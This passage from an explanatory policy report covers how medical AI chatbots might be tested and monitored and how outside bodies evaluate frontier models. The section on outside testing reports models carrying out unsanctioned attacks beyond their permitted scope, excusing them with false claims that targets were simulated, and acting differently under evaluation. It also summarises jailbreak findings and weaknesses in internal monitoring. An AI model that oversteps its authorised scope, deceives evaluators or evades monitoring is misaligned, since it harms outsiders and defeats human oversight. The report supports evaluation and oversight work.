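2. In shadow deployment, it works on live cases while testers record its outputs and keep them out of patients' care.
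3. Standardised patients are actors trained to present a case.
4. In clinician adjudication, clinicians judge how the device handled real cases, with or without blinding.
5. A prospective study follows new patients and may be a randomised trial.

The FDA says that not every device would need a prospective study, and that the choice would depend partly on the device's risk. The product's form also matters. Shadow deployment suits software that drafts X-ray reports, because the image is the same whether or not anyone sees the draft. In 2026 the FDA gave two such products, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, a "Breakthrough" designation, which helps a company through development and review but does not allow it to sell the product.

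A triage chatbot has to ask the patient questions, and it can't do that while hidden from the patient. The company could have it listen to calls on a nurse advice line and record what it would recommend, but the nurse would choose the questions. Retrospective evaluation has the same limitation. Either method could test whether the chatbot draws the right conclusion from the information it is given, but not whether it would ask for the information it needs.

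Actors can answer the chatbot's questions. Testers could tell them to mention a tight chest only if asked, which would imitate how members of the public left out details in the study by Bean, Payne and colleagues. But participants in that study also struggled to pick the correct suggestion from the several the models gave them. Scripted actors and doctors judging the transcripts would show little of that difficulty. For a product this high on the grid, the company should therefore run a randomised trial among people with real symptoms.

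### What to compare the chatbot with

Many triage cases have no single right answer. For these, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a qualified panel that reflects the standard of care, or with "a median clinician in practice". The choice of comparison can change the result. If the median doctor agrees with the panel in 85% of cases and the chatbot agrees in 88%, the chatbot does better than the median doctor but still disagrees with the panel in 12% of cases.

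WSGR also reports that, depending on the intended use, testers might assess the person and the software together. For the triage chatbot, this would mean counting what patients actually do. WSGR adds that the FDA asks whether to compare a device with what people would get without it, such as a delayed specialist review or no care. This comparison would favour the chatbot where few doctors are available, but in a city with a good nurse advice line it might show that the chatbot makes care worse. A trial would therefore have to specify what users would otherwise have done.

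### What would count as a pass

Suppose the company chooses a nurse advice line as the comparator. The nurses recognise 90% of emergencies, and the company wants to show that its chatbot's rate is no more than five percentage points lower. If the true rates are equal, the number of emergencies needed in each group for an 80% chance of success is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × p × (1 − p) / margin²

Here p is the shared rate of 0.90 and the margin is 0.05, so n is about 565. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the usual 2.5% one-sided significance level and the 80% chance of success. If 2% of users have an emergency, the trial needs about 28,000 people per group. With a margin of 0.10, it needs only about 141 emergencies and 7,000 people per group. The company therefore has a strong financial reason to argue for the wider margin, which could let its chatbot pass even if it misses noticeably more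 emergencies than the nurses do.

Over-escalation makes the decision harder. Suppose that among 1,000 users, 20 have an emergency.

| | Missed emergencies | People sent to emergency care needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 2 | 147 |
| Chatbot | 1 | 294 |

The chatbot misses one fewer emergency but sends 147 more people to hospital unnecessarily. It does less harm overall only if one missed emergency is worse than 147 unnecessary trips. The FDA or the company would have to decide how to weigh these errors before anyone could say whether the chatbot passed.

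The FDA expects companies to set their acceptance criteria in advance but has not said how to derive them, and criteria set in advance can still be wrong. WSGR lists the choice of endpoints and sample sizes among the questions the FDA has left open. With ten elements, the agency would also have to decide whether a high score on communication can make up for a low score on recognising danger. That trade-off should not be allowed for a safety claim, so each element that matters to safety would need its own minimum score.

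One reply is that the FDA published the paper to get answers to questions like these. In Question 12, the FDA asks how companies should set sample sizes when a study doesn't use the traditional measures of effectiveness. Innolitics proposes using an automated grader to measure an error rate, checking a subsample by hand, and sizing the study like a trial of sensitivity and specificity. This would determine how precisely to measure the error rate, but it doesn't set the highest acceptable rate.

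Another reply is that pass marks for narrow classifiers also depend on judgement. No formula produced those in the IDx-DR trial, which suggests that the lack of a formula is no reason to reject competency assessment. But for a triage chatbot the agency would have to make many more such judgements than it did for IDx-DR, some about errors nobody has seen yet.

### Whether skills go together in a model

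A licensing exam works partly because people who are good at one part of medicine tend to be good at others. A candidate who correctly answers hard questions about heart failure, kidney disease and pneumonia has probably also learnt about asthma, so the examiners can leave asthma out. A model's abilities can be more uneven.

Suppose two chatbots each handle 100 topics and give 95% correct answers overall. The first is 95% accurate on every topic, while the second is always right on 95 topics and always wrong on the other five. If an exam covers 20 topics chosen at random, there is about a 32% chance that it includes none of those five. The second chatbot would then get a perfect score and do better than the first. A person would be unlikely to have such isolated gaps, since someone who knew nothing about asthma would usually show weakness in related topics too.

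Evidence on real models is mixed. The rankings by Desai and colleagues suggest that models good at one capability tend to be good at others, but that this is much less true of safety. In the study by Bean, Payne and colleagues, a model's exam scores poorly predicted how well the public did when using it.

Because the FDA would test ten elements separately, it need not assume that a chatbot with good clinical knowledge also communicates well. It would still assume that, within each element, performance on the tested cases carries over to untested ones. Assessors can check part of that assumption by rewording questions and testing the chatbot with different groups of users. They could check more of it by holding back whole topics until the end and seeing whether the earlier scores predict the results on those topics. If the predictions were good for many products, regulators would have a reason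 to trust the exam without assuming that chatbots resemble doctors.

### Whether supervised practice carries over

Senior doctors supervise trainees for years and give them more freedom as they improve. Doctors can review thousands of a chatbot's conversations in a few weeks, so a chatbot could have far more supervised cases than any trainee. In this respect, the evidence about a chatbot could be better than the evidence about a new doctor.

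A newly licensed doctor sees a few dozen patients a day, while a chatbot might have millions of users in the first week after its release. Doctors also make different mistakes from one another. If one doctor in 20 believes an outdated rule about a medicine, most patients will get correct advice, and a second opinion will probably catch the mistake. If a chatbot has learnt that rule, every user who asks may get the wrong answer. An error rate that is acceptable for one doctor may therefore be too high for a product that a whole country uses. The manufacturer could limit this risk by releasing the chatbot in a few clinics first and expanding as results came in.

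### Whether anyone is accountable

A doctor who makes a serious mistake can be sued and can lose their licence and income, which gives them a reason to take care in every case, including those no examiner thought of. A model has no licence or income to lose. A doctor who feels unsure can also call a colleague. The FDA's test of uncertainty would measure whether a chatbot defers when it should, but only on the cases in the test.

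The manufacturer can be accountable in the model's place. The FDA would require the manufacturer to show that the finished device is safe, and can act against the company if the device later causes harm. But this pressure affects how the company designs the product, not how the model responds to a particular patient. It may also lead a company that fears lawsuits over missed emergencies to protect itself with a design that sends too many people to hospital. Liability alone would probably not discourage this over-escalation, so the FDA's decision to count it as a failure is important.

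The supplier of the underlying model is harder to hold responsible. Its model may have caused the error, but the device manufacturer submits the application, and the FDA would let the supplier decide whether to file information about the model. The analogy with a licensed doctor is weakest here, because a doctor's judgement is not a component that another company can replace.

### What has happened since comments closed

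The comment period ended on 19 October 2026. *GenAI*, from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs, reports more than 500 comments with widely differing advice. According to Reuter (2026) in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, the comments came from patients, health care providers and companies.

In its comment, the Chamber of Commerce rejects the idea of "generalized competency". It wants the FDA to avoid implying that software has human-like competence, and to test the particular tasks a device has to perform under its intended use, such as gathering information, choosing treatment options and recognising when to escalate. These tasks are close to the FDA's own elements, and the FDA would also judge each device for its intended use, so the two seem to disagree less in practice than in wording. The Chamber is right to object to the word, though, because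 a patient who hears that a chatbot has passed a "competency assessment" may assume that it has a doctor's general good sense. The Chamber also asks for examples of when shadow deployment would be enough to support an application.

In an earlier round of comments to the FDA, the device makers' association AdvaMed called the current framework "likely sufficiently robust" for generative AI and asked the agency to refine existing methods, RAPS reported. That position is easier to defend for a narrow product such as an emergency detector than for the triage chatbot, whose questions and explanations also need testing.

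In early November the FDA was still planning to develop a policy. Covington had warned in August that formal guidance could take months or years. It noted that the agency began its work on earlier kinds of AI with a discussion paper in 2019 and produced its main guidance only years later.

Congress may act in the meantime. Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate health committee, has released a draft bill called the PATIENT AI Act. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* reports that the bill would specify which AI health products the FDA oversees and let the agency review software changes on a rolling basis. Cassidy is taking comments until 1 December 2026.

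## Testing the general-purpose model from outside the company

A company that builds a triage chatbot on somebody else's model can test its own product, but any fault in the model may also appear in every other product built on it. Some outside testers therefore examine the general-purpose model itself, before anyone has fixed a use for it. The most prominent include the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), its American counterpart CAISI, and nonprofits such as METR. Much of their work concerns dangers on a national scale, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Because the model has no fixed use, they have no population of cases to sample and can't estimate an error rate as the IDx-DR trial did. They ask narrower questions about the model instead.

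### Three kinds of test

| Kind of test | Question | Claim that a result can support |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can the model do this if somebody directs it to and helps it? | It can do at least this much, or it probably can't, even after a serious effort |
| Safeguards | How hard is it to get round the protections? | People with this much skill and time will mostly fail |
| Tendencies | What does the model do when nobody has asked for harm? | In situations like these, it does this more often than another model does |

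If a developer has shown that its model is unable to help with a given harm, the developer needs no further tests for that harm. Otherwise, it has to test the model's safeguards, because people may try to use the model to cause the harm, and the model's tendencies, because the model may cause the harm unprompted.

### A simulated attack on a company network

In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated corporate network. Taking over the network required 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it was the first model to finish, and it did so in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

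With ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. This uncertainty hardly matters for a capability claim, because a single success proves the model can do the task. An attacker who made five independent attempts, each with a 30% chance of succeeding, would have an 83% chance of at least one success.

A failed test proves much less about a model's abilities than a successful one. Mythos Preview could not complete a second range, which simulated industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems, so AISI does not conclude that the model is bad at attacking industrial equipment. AISI also capped how much computing each attempt could use, and the model was still improving when it reached the cap.

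AISI got the 3 in 10 result by telling the model to attack and giving it access to the network, which very few users will do, so the figure is not a rate of harm among users. The network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI limits its conclusion to small, weakly defended systems that the attacker can already reach.

AISI then built harder ranges. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in December two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over a much better protected network in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A developer that had cited GPT-5.6 Sol's failures as evidence that its models lacked this ability would have needed a new argument for the next generation.

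This result has caveats too. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, which would make the test harder than many real attacks in that respect.

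### How hard the safeguards are to beat

Safeguard testers act as attackers and record how much effort they need. One measure is the time needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way of getting round a model's safety rules. According to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that time rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. The AI Security Institute still found some way past the safeguards of every system it had tested.

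The hours of expert work needed to jailbreak a model are a real obstacle for a casual user but a smaller one for a criminal group. Once somebody publishes a working jailbreak, the next person may need no time. A safety claim based on those hours therefore has to specify the attacker and assume that the developer will quickly find and block published jailbreaks.

Developers more often report a refusal rate. On its own set of cyber jailbreak tests, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who made ten would still have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also monitors accounts, and a test of refusals alone doesn't measure whether the monitoring would stop that person before they succeeded.

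A safeguard test can also give false reassurance if it ends too soon. In 2025 CAISI found two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers at first thought nobody could exploit these weaknesses. After more analysis, they combined the two with a way of misleading the AI agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time.

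### Harm that nobody requested

The second AISI result, from *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), concerns the model's tendencies. The researchers gave a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra a series of difficult security exercises, each of which named the systems it was allowed to attack. They tested whether it would instead attack outsiders by slipping harmful code into software that other people maintain and use. Other AI models simulated the whole environment, so no real person was at risk.

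The researchers had an AI model write 100 scenarios, with guidance on the kinds of situation likely to bring out the behaviour, and ran each scenario five times. Most scenarios began after many failed attempts, with internet access apparently left on by accident. The researchers switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, although GPT-5.5 faced fewer scenarios. Runs of the same scenario are not independent. If the correlation between them were 0.5, 500 runs would give only as much information as about 167 independent runs, and the margin of error on 29.2% would be about seven percentage points. The gap between Astra and Sol is much larger than that. The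 rates also understate how often the models would have attacked if given longer, because some runs hit their limit at an early stage.

The percentage depends heavily on how the researchers wrote the scenarios. In the ten scenarios that had most often produced the behaviour in early tests, Astra completed an attack in 26 of 50 runs (52%). When Souly and colleagues added one sentence to those ten, stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, the count fell to 4 of 49 (8%). Nobody knows which version is closer to the instructions that real users write.

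To get from this test to a rate of harm in use, an assessor would need two more numbers:

attacks per run in use = share of runs like the scenarios × rate of attack in them × share of attacks that safeguards miss

AISI measured only the middle one. For illustration, if one run in 100,000 resembled the scenarios and the safeguards missed 5% of attacks, there would be about one missed attack per seven million runs. A service with ten million runs a day would have one or two a day. Both assumed numbers are guesses, and the first could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction.

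Evaluation awareness also makes the result harder to interpret. Awareness of being tested made misconduct rarer in the tests of OpenAI's o3 model, but it may have made misconduct more common here, because Astra sometimes justified an attack on the grounds that the target was simulated. Souly and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the rise in misconduct between models. But they found that Astra also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and that some of the "errors" it cited as signs of a simulation did not exist.

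The best evidence that such behaviour also occurs outside simulations comes from an accident. In July 2026 AISI ran one security challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its classifiers off, took the other two. These figures come from one challenge, so they don't measure a rate among users either. AISI has since run eight recent models through 100 simulated scenarios based on the incident, which it describes in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026).

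The tendency test can be used to compare models in one kind of situation, and its results give a good reason not to rely on the model's own restraint there. The test's designers say they are very unlikely to have found every relevant kind of bad behaviour. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make such results informative outside the settings that testers used (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

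### What outside testers need

AISI could not have obtained the Astra result through the public product. The classifiers would have blocked much of the behaviour, and the testers would not have seen the model's full written reasoning, which showed that the model had often thought about the limits of the exercise before breaking them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts what testers need into access to the model, information about it and time, and defines three levels of access.

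| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | "Black-box": send inputs and read outputs | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | "Grey-box": also see some internal values and retrain the model on the testers' own data | Substantial | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | "White-box": see and alter all the internal values | Comprehensive | A step-change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the result |

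Black-box access, as Charnock and colleagues define it, can include the model's written reasoning, a version without refusal training, and the option of switching off safety classifiers. By that definition, AISI's test of Astra needed only black-box methods. The deeper levels of access matter most when testers want to show that an ability is absent. If a model fails a task, they can retrain it on examples to see whether it had the ability all along. Inspecting its internal values may also reveal behaviour that no prompt has brought out.

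Testers can interpret their results better when they have information about the model and how it was developed. A model might answer a dangerous question poorly because it lacks the knowledge or because it is following standing instructions to hold back, and testers who can read those instructions can tell which. If they know how much hazardous material went into the training data, they can decide where to test more thoroughly. If they can also see the developer's own test results, they can check whether the developer published only the favourable ones.

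Time determines how much of this access testers can use. Charnock and colleagues say that in one to three weeks, testers can usually apply existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. Longer assessments cost more, and the developer may keep changing the model while the testers work, so the version they examined may differ from the one the public gets.

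### Keeping the model secure during a test

Deeper access increases the damage that a careless or dishonest tester could do. Somebody who could copy the model's weights, the numbers that training has produced, could run it without any safeguards. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, still argue for going beyond black-box tests, which they liken to doing biology without a microscope. They recommend several layers of protection:

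- secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer where testers' programs can run on the model without anyone copying it;
- differential privacy, which adds a little random noise to results so that nobody can reconstruct the confidential data behind them;
- work on the developer's premises under strict rules;
- confidentiality agreements and other contracts;
- national authorities that accredit testers.

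Tlaie and Farrell would prefer on-site work but considered it unfeasible in 2025. Charnock and colleagues note that the technical tools need to become more efficient on very large computations, and that enclaves require all parties to be online at once. A simpler arrangement is to keep the model on the developer's servers and let testers send it a restricted set of commands.

Testers also have to keep the model from harming people outside the test. AISI's July incident began as a routine evaluation and ended with agents acting against real people. The following month, as OpenAI prepared to have outsiders test Astra, it said it would give them recommended security controls for the riskier work. Such controls require money and skilled staff, which small testing groups may lack.

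### Rules and promises

The EU's Code of Practice asks the developers that sign it to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. It treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. The Code does not specify what access is appropriate. It allows for "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes, and Charnock and colleagues designed their three levels of access to match those phrases.

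Illinois has an audit law, but at the US federal level outside evaluation depends on voluntary promises. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Later that month six technology companies signed a White House accord that includes working with an independent external auditor or evaluator. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) notes that it was still unclear who would fund these evaluators, what they could see and to whom they would report.

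Publication was the hardest point. Amodei had said evaluators should publish their key findings without editorial control by the company. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing people familiar with the talks, reports that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

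Ten days later, Anthropic announced its terms with METR, which Reuters describes in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI followed on 16 November, announcing agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi quotes Apollo's terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
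|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Depends on what the assessment needs |
| Redactions | Narrow ones; METR can dispute them in public | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

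Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators, but argues that access based on each assessment's needs falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

METR's terms are also the most generous that Anthropic offers. The company is developing three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest one do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier for its review of Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks. So a reader of an "independent" review needs to know which tier the reviewers were in.

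### Arguing that a model is safe enough

None of these tests produces a single score that a regulator could compare with a pass mark. A safety case is an alternative. AISI uses the term for an organised argument that a system is safe in one specified setting, either during training or in use. The developer states the overall claim, divides it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and gives evidence for each. An assessor then looks for false claims and inferences that don't follow. The reasoning behind IDx-DR's authorisation had this form, and its evidence included the trial's error rates and the consequences of a missed case.

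A developer that wants to offer a new model to the public might claim that this will not lead to many more successful attacks on company networks. It could argue that the model is unable to carry out such attacks, and AISI published a template for this kind of argument in 2024. After the results for Mythos Preview and Astra, a developer with a model of similar strength can no longer argue this and has to rely on safeguards instead. AISI published an example of a safeguards argument in 2025. The smaller claims supporting it might be that the model refuses nearly all such requests, that monitoring detects people who keep trying, and that the company can cut them off before they do damage. Since AISI has found a way round every system it tested, the argument would depend mostly on the second and third claims, and an assessor should spend most of the available time on those.

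Apollo's assessment at OpenAI deals with a different danger, that models might secretly work against the company while its staff use them. It examines four claims:

1. Training did not reward the models for subversion.
2. Strong tests and red teaming do not bring it out.
3. The models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim depends on the fourth, because an absence of recorded attempts means little if nobody could have detected one. There is already evidence against the fourth. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new weaknesses. That finding also weakens the third claim, and a score alone would not have shown why.

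An outside reader can also reject the argument. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's case about the risks of automated AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk.

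A safety case can still be well argued and wrong. The developer chooses the claims, so a danger nobody thought of will be missing from the safety case, as it would be from a test set. A long document may also persuade readers who can't see the confidential evidence. These are reasons to have someone outside the company try to refute the argument, with enough access to check the facts.

### Independence, secrecy and the missing pass mark

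Developers choose their own evaluators and sometimes pay them. Anthropic will directly pay Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it accepts access to the models and free use of them, which a developer could withdraw.

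METR criticised Anthropic's report in May and got much deeper access from Anthropic in October. This is encouraging evidence for the arrangement, but it is only one case. IDx also paid for the trial of its own product, and the result was still credible because contractors controlled the software and data, and the FDA judged the evidence. Who pays would matter less for general-purpose models too if an authority accredited the evaluators, as Tlaie and Farrell propose, and someone other than the developer judged the results.

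Evaluators also need employees to speak freely. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of them reports that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff.

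Companies have a legitimate interest in protecting their trade secrets, since an evaluator who knows how one developer trains its models could carry that knowledge to a rival. But the same facts can be important evidence about risk. A partial solution is for evaluators to see the secret information, publish their conclusions and state whether redactions affected them. METR did this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR on this, but they no longer have to rely on the companies alone.

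The shortage of qualified people is harder to solve. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a leading AI developer, and that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Small teams can find serious faults, as the two people who attacked OpenAI's monitoring did in three weeks. But if six people find nothing, they may have run out of time, so the result is weak evidence of safety. Common standards would save some of the time that evaluators now spend negotiating terms with each company.

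Even a large and independent team would have no agreed standard to apply. AISI could establish that Astra attacked outsiders in 29.2% of simulated runs, but there is no rule for deciding whether 29.2%, 6.3% or 0.1% is acceptable. A safety case is an argument that the risk is low enough for one stated use, so it may not need a universal pass mark, but somebody still has to decide what "low enough" means and whether the argument succeeds. The FDA did both for IDx-DR, and could have kept the product off the market. METR could publish its view that Anthropic's argument was inadequate, but it had no power to hold back a model.

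## Monitoring after release

Post-deployment monitoring means collecting and reviewing evidence of how a product behaves and what effects it has after release. Once a chatbot is on the market, its maker can see who uses it and what they ask. This evidence comes from real users with their own problems, and from far more conversations than any test includes. But somebody still has to judge those conversations, and by then people have already been exposed to any harm in them.

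Hospitals have also argued for monitoring AI devices in use. The trade magazine 24x7 reports that the American Hospital Association told the FDA that the current system has gaps in monitoring these devices after deployment, when some risks of adaptive AI may first appear.

### Trading certainty before sale for monitoring afterwards

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device's benefits and risks if the manufacturer monitors the device more closely after sale. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency's reason is that a review before sale probably can't fully capture how such a variable and changing device will behave.

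Yujan Shrestha of the consultancy Innolitics proposed this trade at the FDA advisory committee's meeting in November 2024. Innolitics argues that a study before sale measures one version of a product in one group of people, months before launch, and can bankrupt a company before it has sold anything. Monitoring continues for as long as the product is in use and can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics works for the manufacturers who would save money, but its argument is good for chatbots because their users are hard to sample in advance.

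But monitoring mostly protects later users, while a study before sale protects the first ones. The company's incentives also change, because it must finish the study before it can earn any revenue, but an unfavourable finding after sale could reduce that revenue. Accepting monitoring in place of evidence before sale therefore makes sense only if the FDA can compel a company to monitor its product and can act quickly on the results.

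The FDA has some of the powers it would need. Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets it require manufacturers to collect and analyse data on a marketed device (Coleman, *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, 2025). Coleman proposes focusing this scrutiny on AI devices whose outputs give objective grounds for concern about consistency. The FDA can also attach conditions when it creates a new category of device. At the November 2024 meeting, an official cited authorised sepsis software as an example and stressed controls such as a plan for measuring performance after sale (FDA, *Summary Minutes for Day 2*, 2024).

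Lenz thinks the FDA's monitoring ideas may still require new legal authority. She also points out that existing guidance on weighing benefits and risks already says that collecting data after sale may allow the agency to authorise a device while questions about its effectiveness remain. In her experience, the FDA has been reluctant to do this. The agency has been more willing in its TEMPO pilot, which lets the makers of some digital health devices offer them without premarket authorisation while collecting data on how they perform.

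Some manufacturers' groups have resisted strict monitoring rules. MedTech Dive reports that AdvaMed warned the FDA against "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements", and that the Medical Device Manufacturers Association argued that locked models may not need monitoring. Exempting locked models may be reasonable for a retinal classifier tied to one camera, but a chatbot's users can start asking different questions even if its model never changes. If the FDA accepted less evidence before sale and then failed to secure monitoring afterwards, patients would be worse off than under the present rules.

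### Releasing in stages

At the 2024 meeting, Steven Posnack suggested a "prescale" phase in which a device would operate on a limited scale, under controlled conditions, before nationwide release. Keith Dreyer of the hospital group Mass General Brigham replied that some institutions already validate AI tools locally before full clinical use. The FDA's summary of the committee's advice also mentions an interim deployment phase.

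The rule of three shows how such a release could work. Suppose testers find no instance of a serious harm in 3,000 independent conversations, which puts the upper bound on its rate at 0.1%. At that rate, the next 30,000 conversations would include about 30 harmful ones. If reviewers check all 30,000 and find none, the bound falls to 0.01%, and the company can allow 300,000 more with the same worst case of about 30 harmful conversations.

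| Clean conversations so far | Upper bound on the harm rate | Conversations in the next stage | Harmful ones expected at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 30,000 | 30 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 300,000 | 30 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 3,000,000 | 30 |

A company that reviewed conversations as they happened and paused at the first harmful one would usually stop long before the thirtieth. This calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every harm and that later users resemble the early ones. But patients at a teaching hospital that volunteers for the first stage may differ from people who use the chatbot alone at home.

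Whether it is acceptable to trade some harm for earlier access to a useful product also depends on how serious the harm is. Thirty needless clinic visits might be acceptable, but thirty deaths would not be.

### Repeat tests and drift

The FDA's paper suggests three kinds of monitoring: repeating the original tests, having clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watching for drift.

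In a repeat test, the company runs the same kind of test on the product as it did before sale and checks that it still meets the original thresholds. This can reveal that an update has made the answers worse. Shrestha would run the test every night, using a language model to invent cases that resemble each hospital's patients and another automated step to supply the correct answers. A hospital might then learn of a supplier's unannounced update the next morning. But the cases come from the company, so the test can't show that patients have begun asking about something the company never considered.

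Drift detection compares current inputs with earlier ones to look for that kind of change. The 2024 committee recommended comparing each site's data with the data used to train the device. This takes fairly little work because nobody has to judge the answers. If the share of questions about combining medicines rises from 5% to 6%, for example, random samples of 20,000 conversations a week will nearly always show a clear difference. Dreyer told the committee that in radiology, monitoring typically reveals when a change in scanner settings or data collection has degraded an AI tool's performance. The hospital then restores the old settings or stops using the tool for that purpose. For a chatbot, the company can use a change in the questions to decide which answers to check, but somebody still has to read those answers to find out whether they are worse.

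### Expert review

Nina Kottler of Radiology Partners, a large group of radiology practices, described one such review to the committee. Her company studied a generative system that drafts the summary of a radiologist's report. An expert panel reviewed 3,000 reports and found clinically significant errors in 4.8% of the AI drafts. After radiologists edited the drafts, the rate fell to 1%. If the reports were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the 4.8% figure is about 4.1% to 5.6%, which is precise enough to be useful.

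The panel's work also showed what kinds of error to look for. Kottler's categories include wrong numbers, the wrong side of the body, missed findings and unsuitable recommendations. Knowing these, a company can add checks for a particular fault, and radiologists can edit more carefully.

Radiologists edit these drafts anyway, so the committee suggested monitoring their corrections as possible signs of error. One of its members, Peter Elkin, cautioned that a single clinician's edit isn't necessarily right, and that evaluators may need several experts or information about what later happened to the patient. A chatbot that people use at home produces no record of corrections, because no professional reads its answers before the user acts on them.

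Dale Webster of Google told the meeting that generative outputs require human judgement, which makes large-scale monitoring slow and costly. The FDA has asked whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the work. Hall Render notes that the agency recognises it would have to evaluate those agents too.

### How many conversations to review

Suppose 0.1% of a chatbot's conversations are harmful, and reviewers read 2,000 randomly chosen conversations each week without making any mistakes. They should expect to find two harmful ones. The number will vary by chance, roughly following a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare and independent events:

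P(exactly k harmful conversations) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

Here λ is the expected number. If the company sets an alarm at five or more, chance alone will trigger it in about 5% of weeks, or two to three times a year. If the true rate doubles to 0.2%, λ rises to four, and the alarm will sound in only 37% of weeks.

With 20,000 conversations a week, the expected number is 20, and an alarm set at 28 gives about the same rate of false alarms. If the expected number doubles to 40, the alarm goes off in about 98% of weeks. However, reviewing them at two minutes per conversation takes 667 hours a week, the work of about 17 full-time reviewers.

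The smaller sample would take an average of 2.7 weeks to detect the doubling. In each of those weeks, a chatbot with ten million conversations a day would have about 70,000 extra harmful conversations. The company could instead add up four weeks of small samples and set the alarm at 14, which would catch a doubling about 73% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of about 3% per four-week period. This would require fewer reviewers than the larger sample, but the company may have to wait the full four weeks to detect the doubling.

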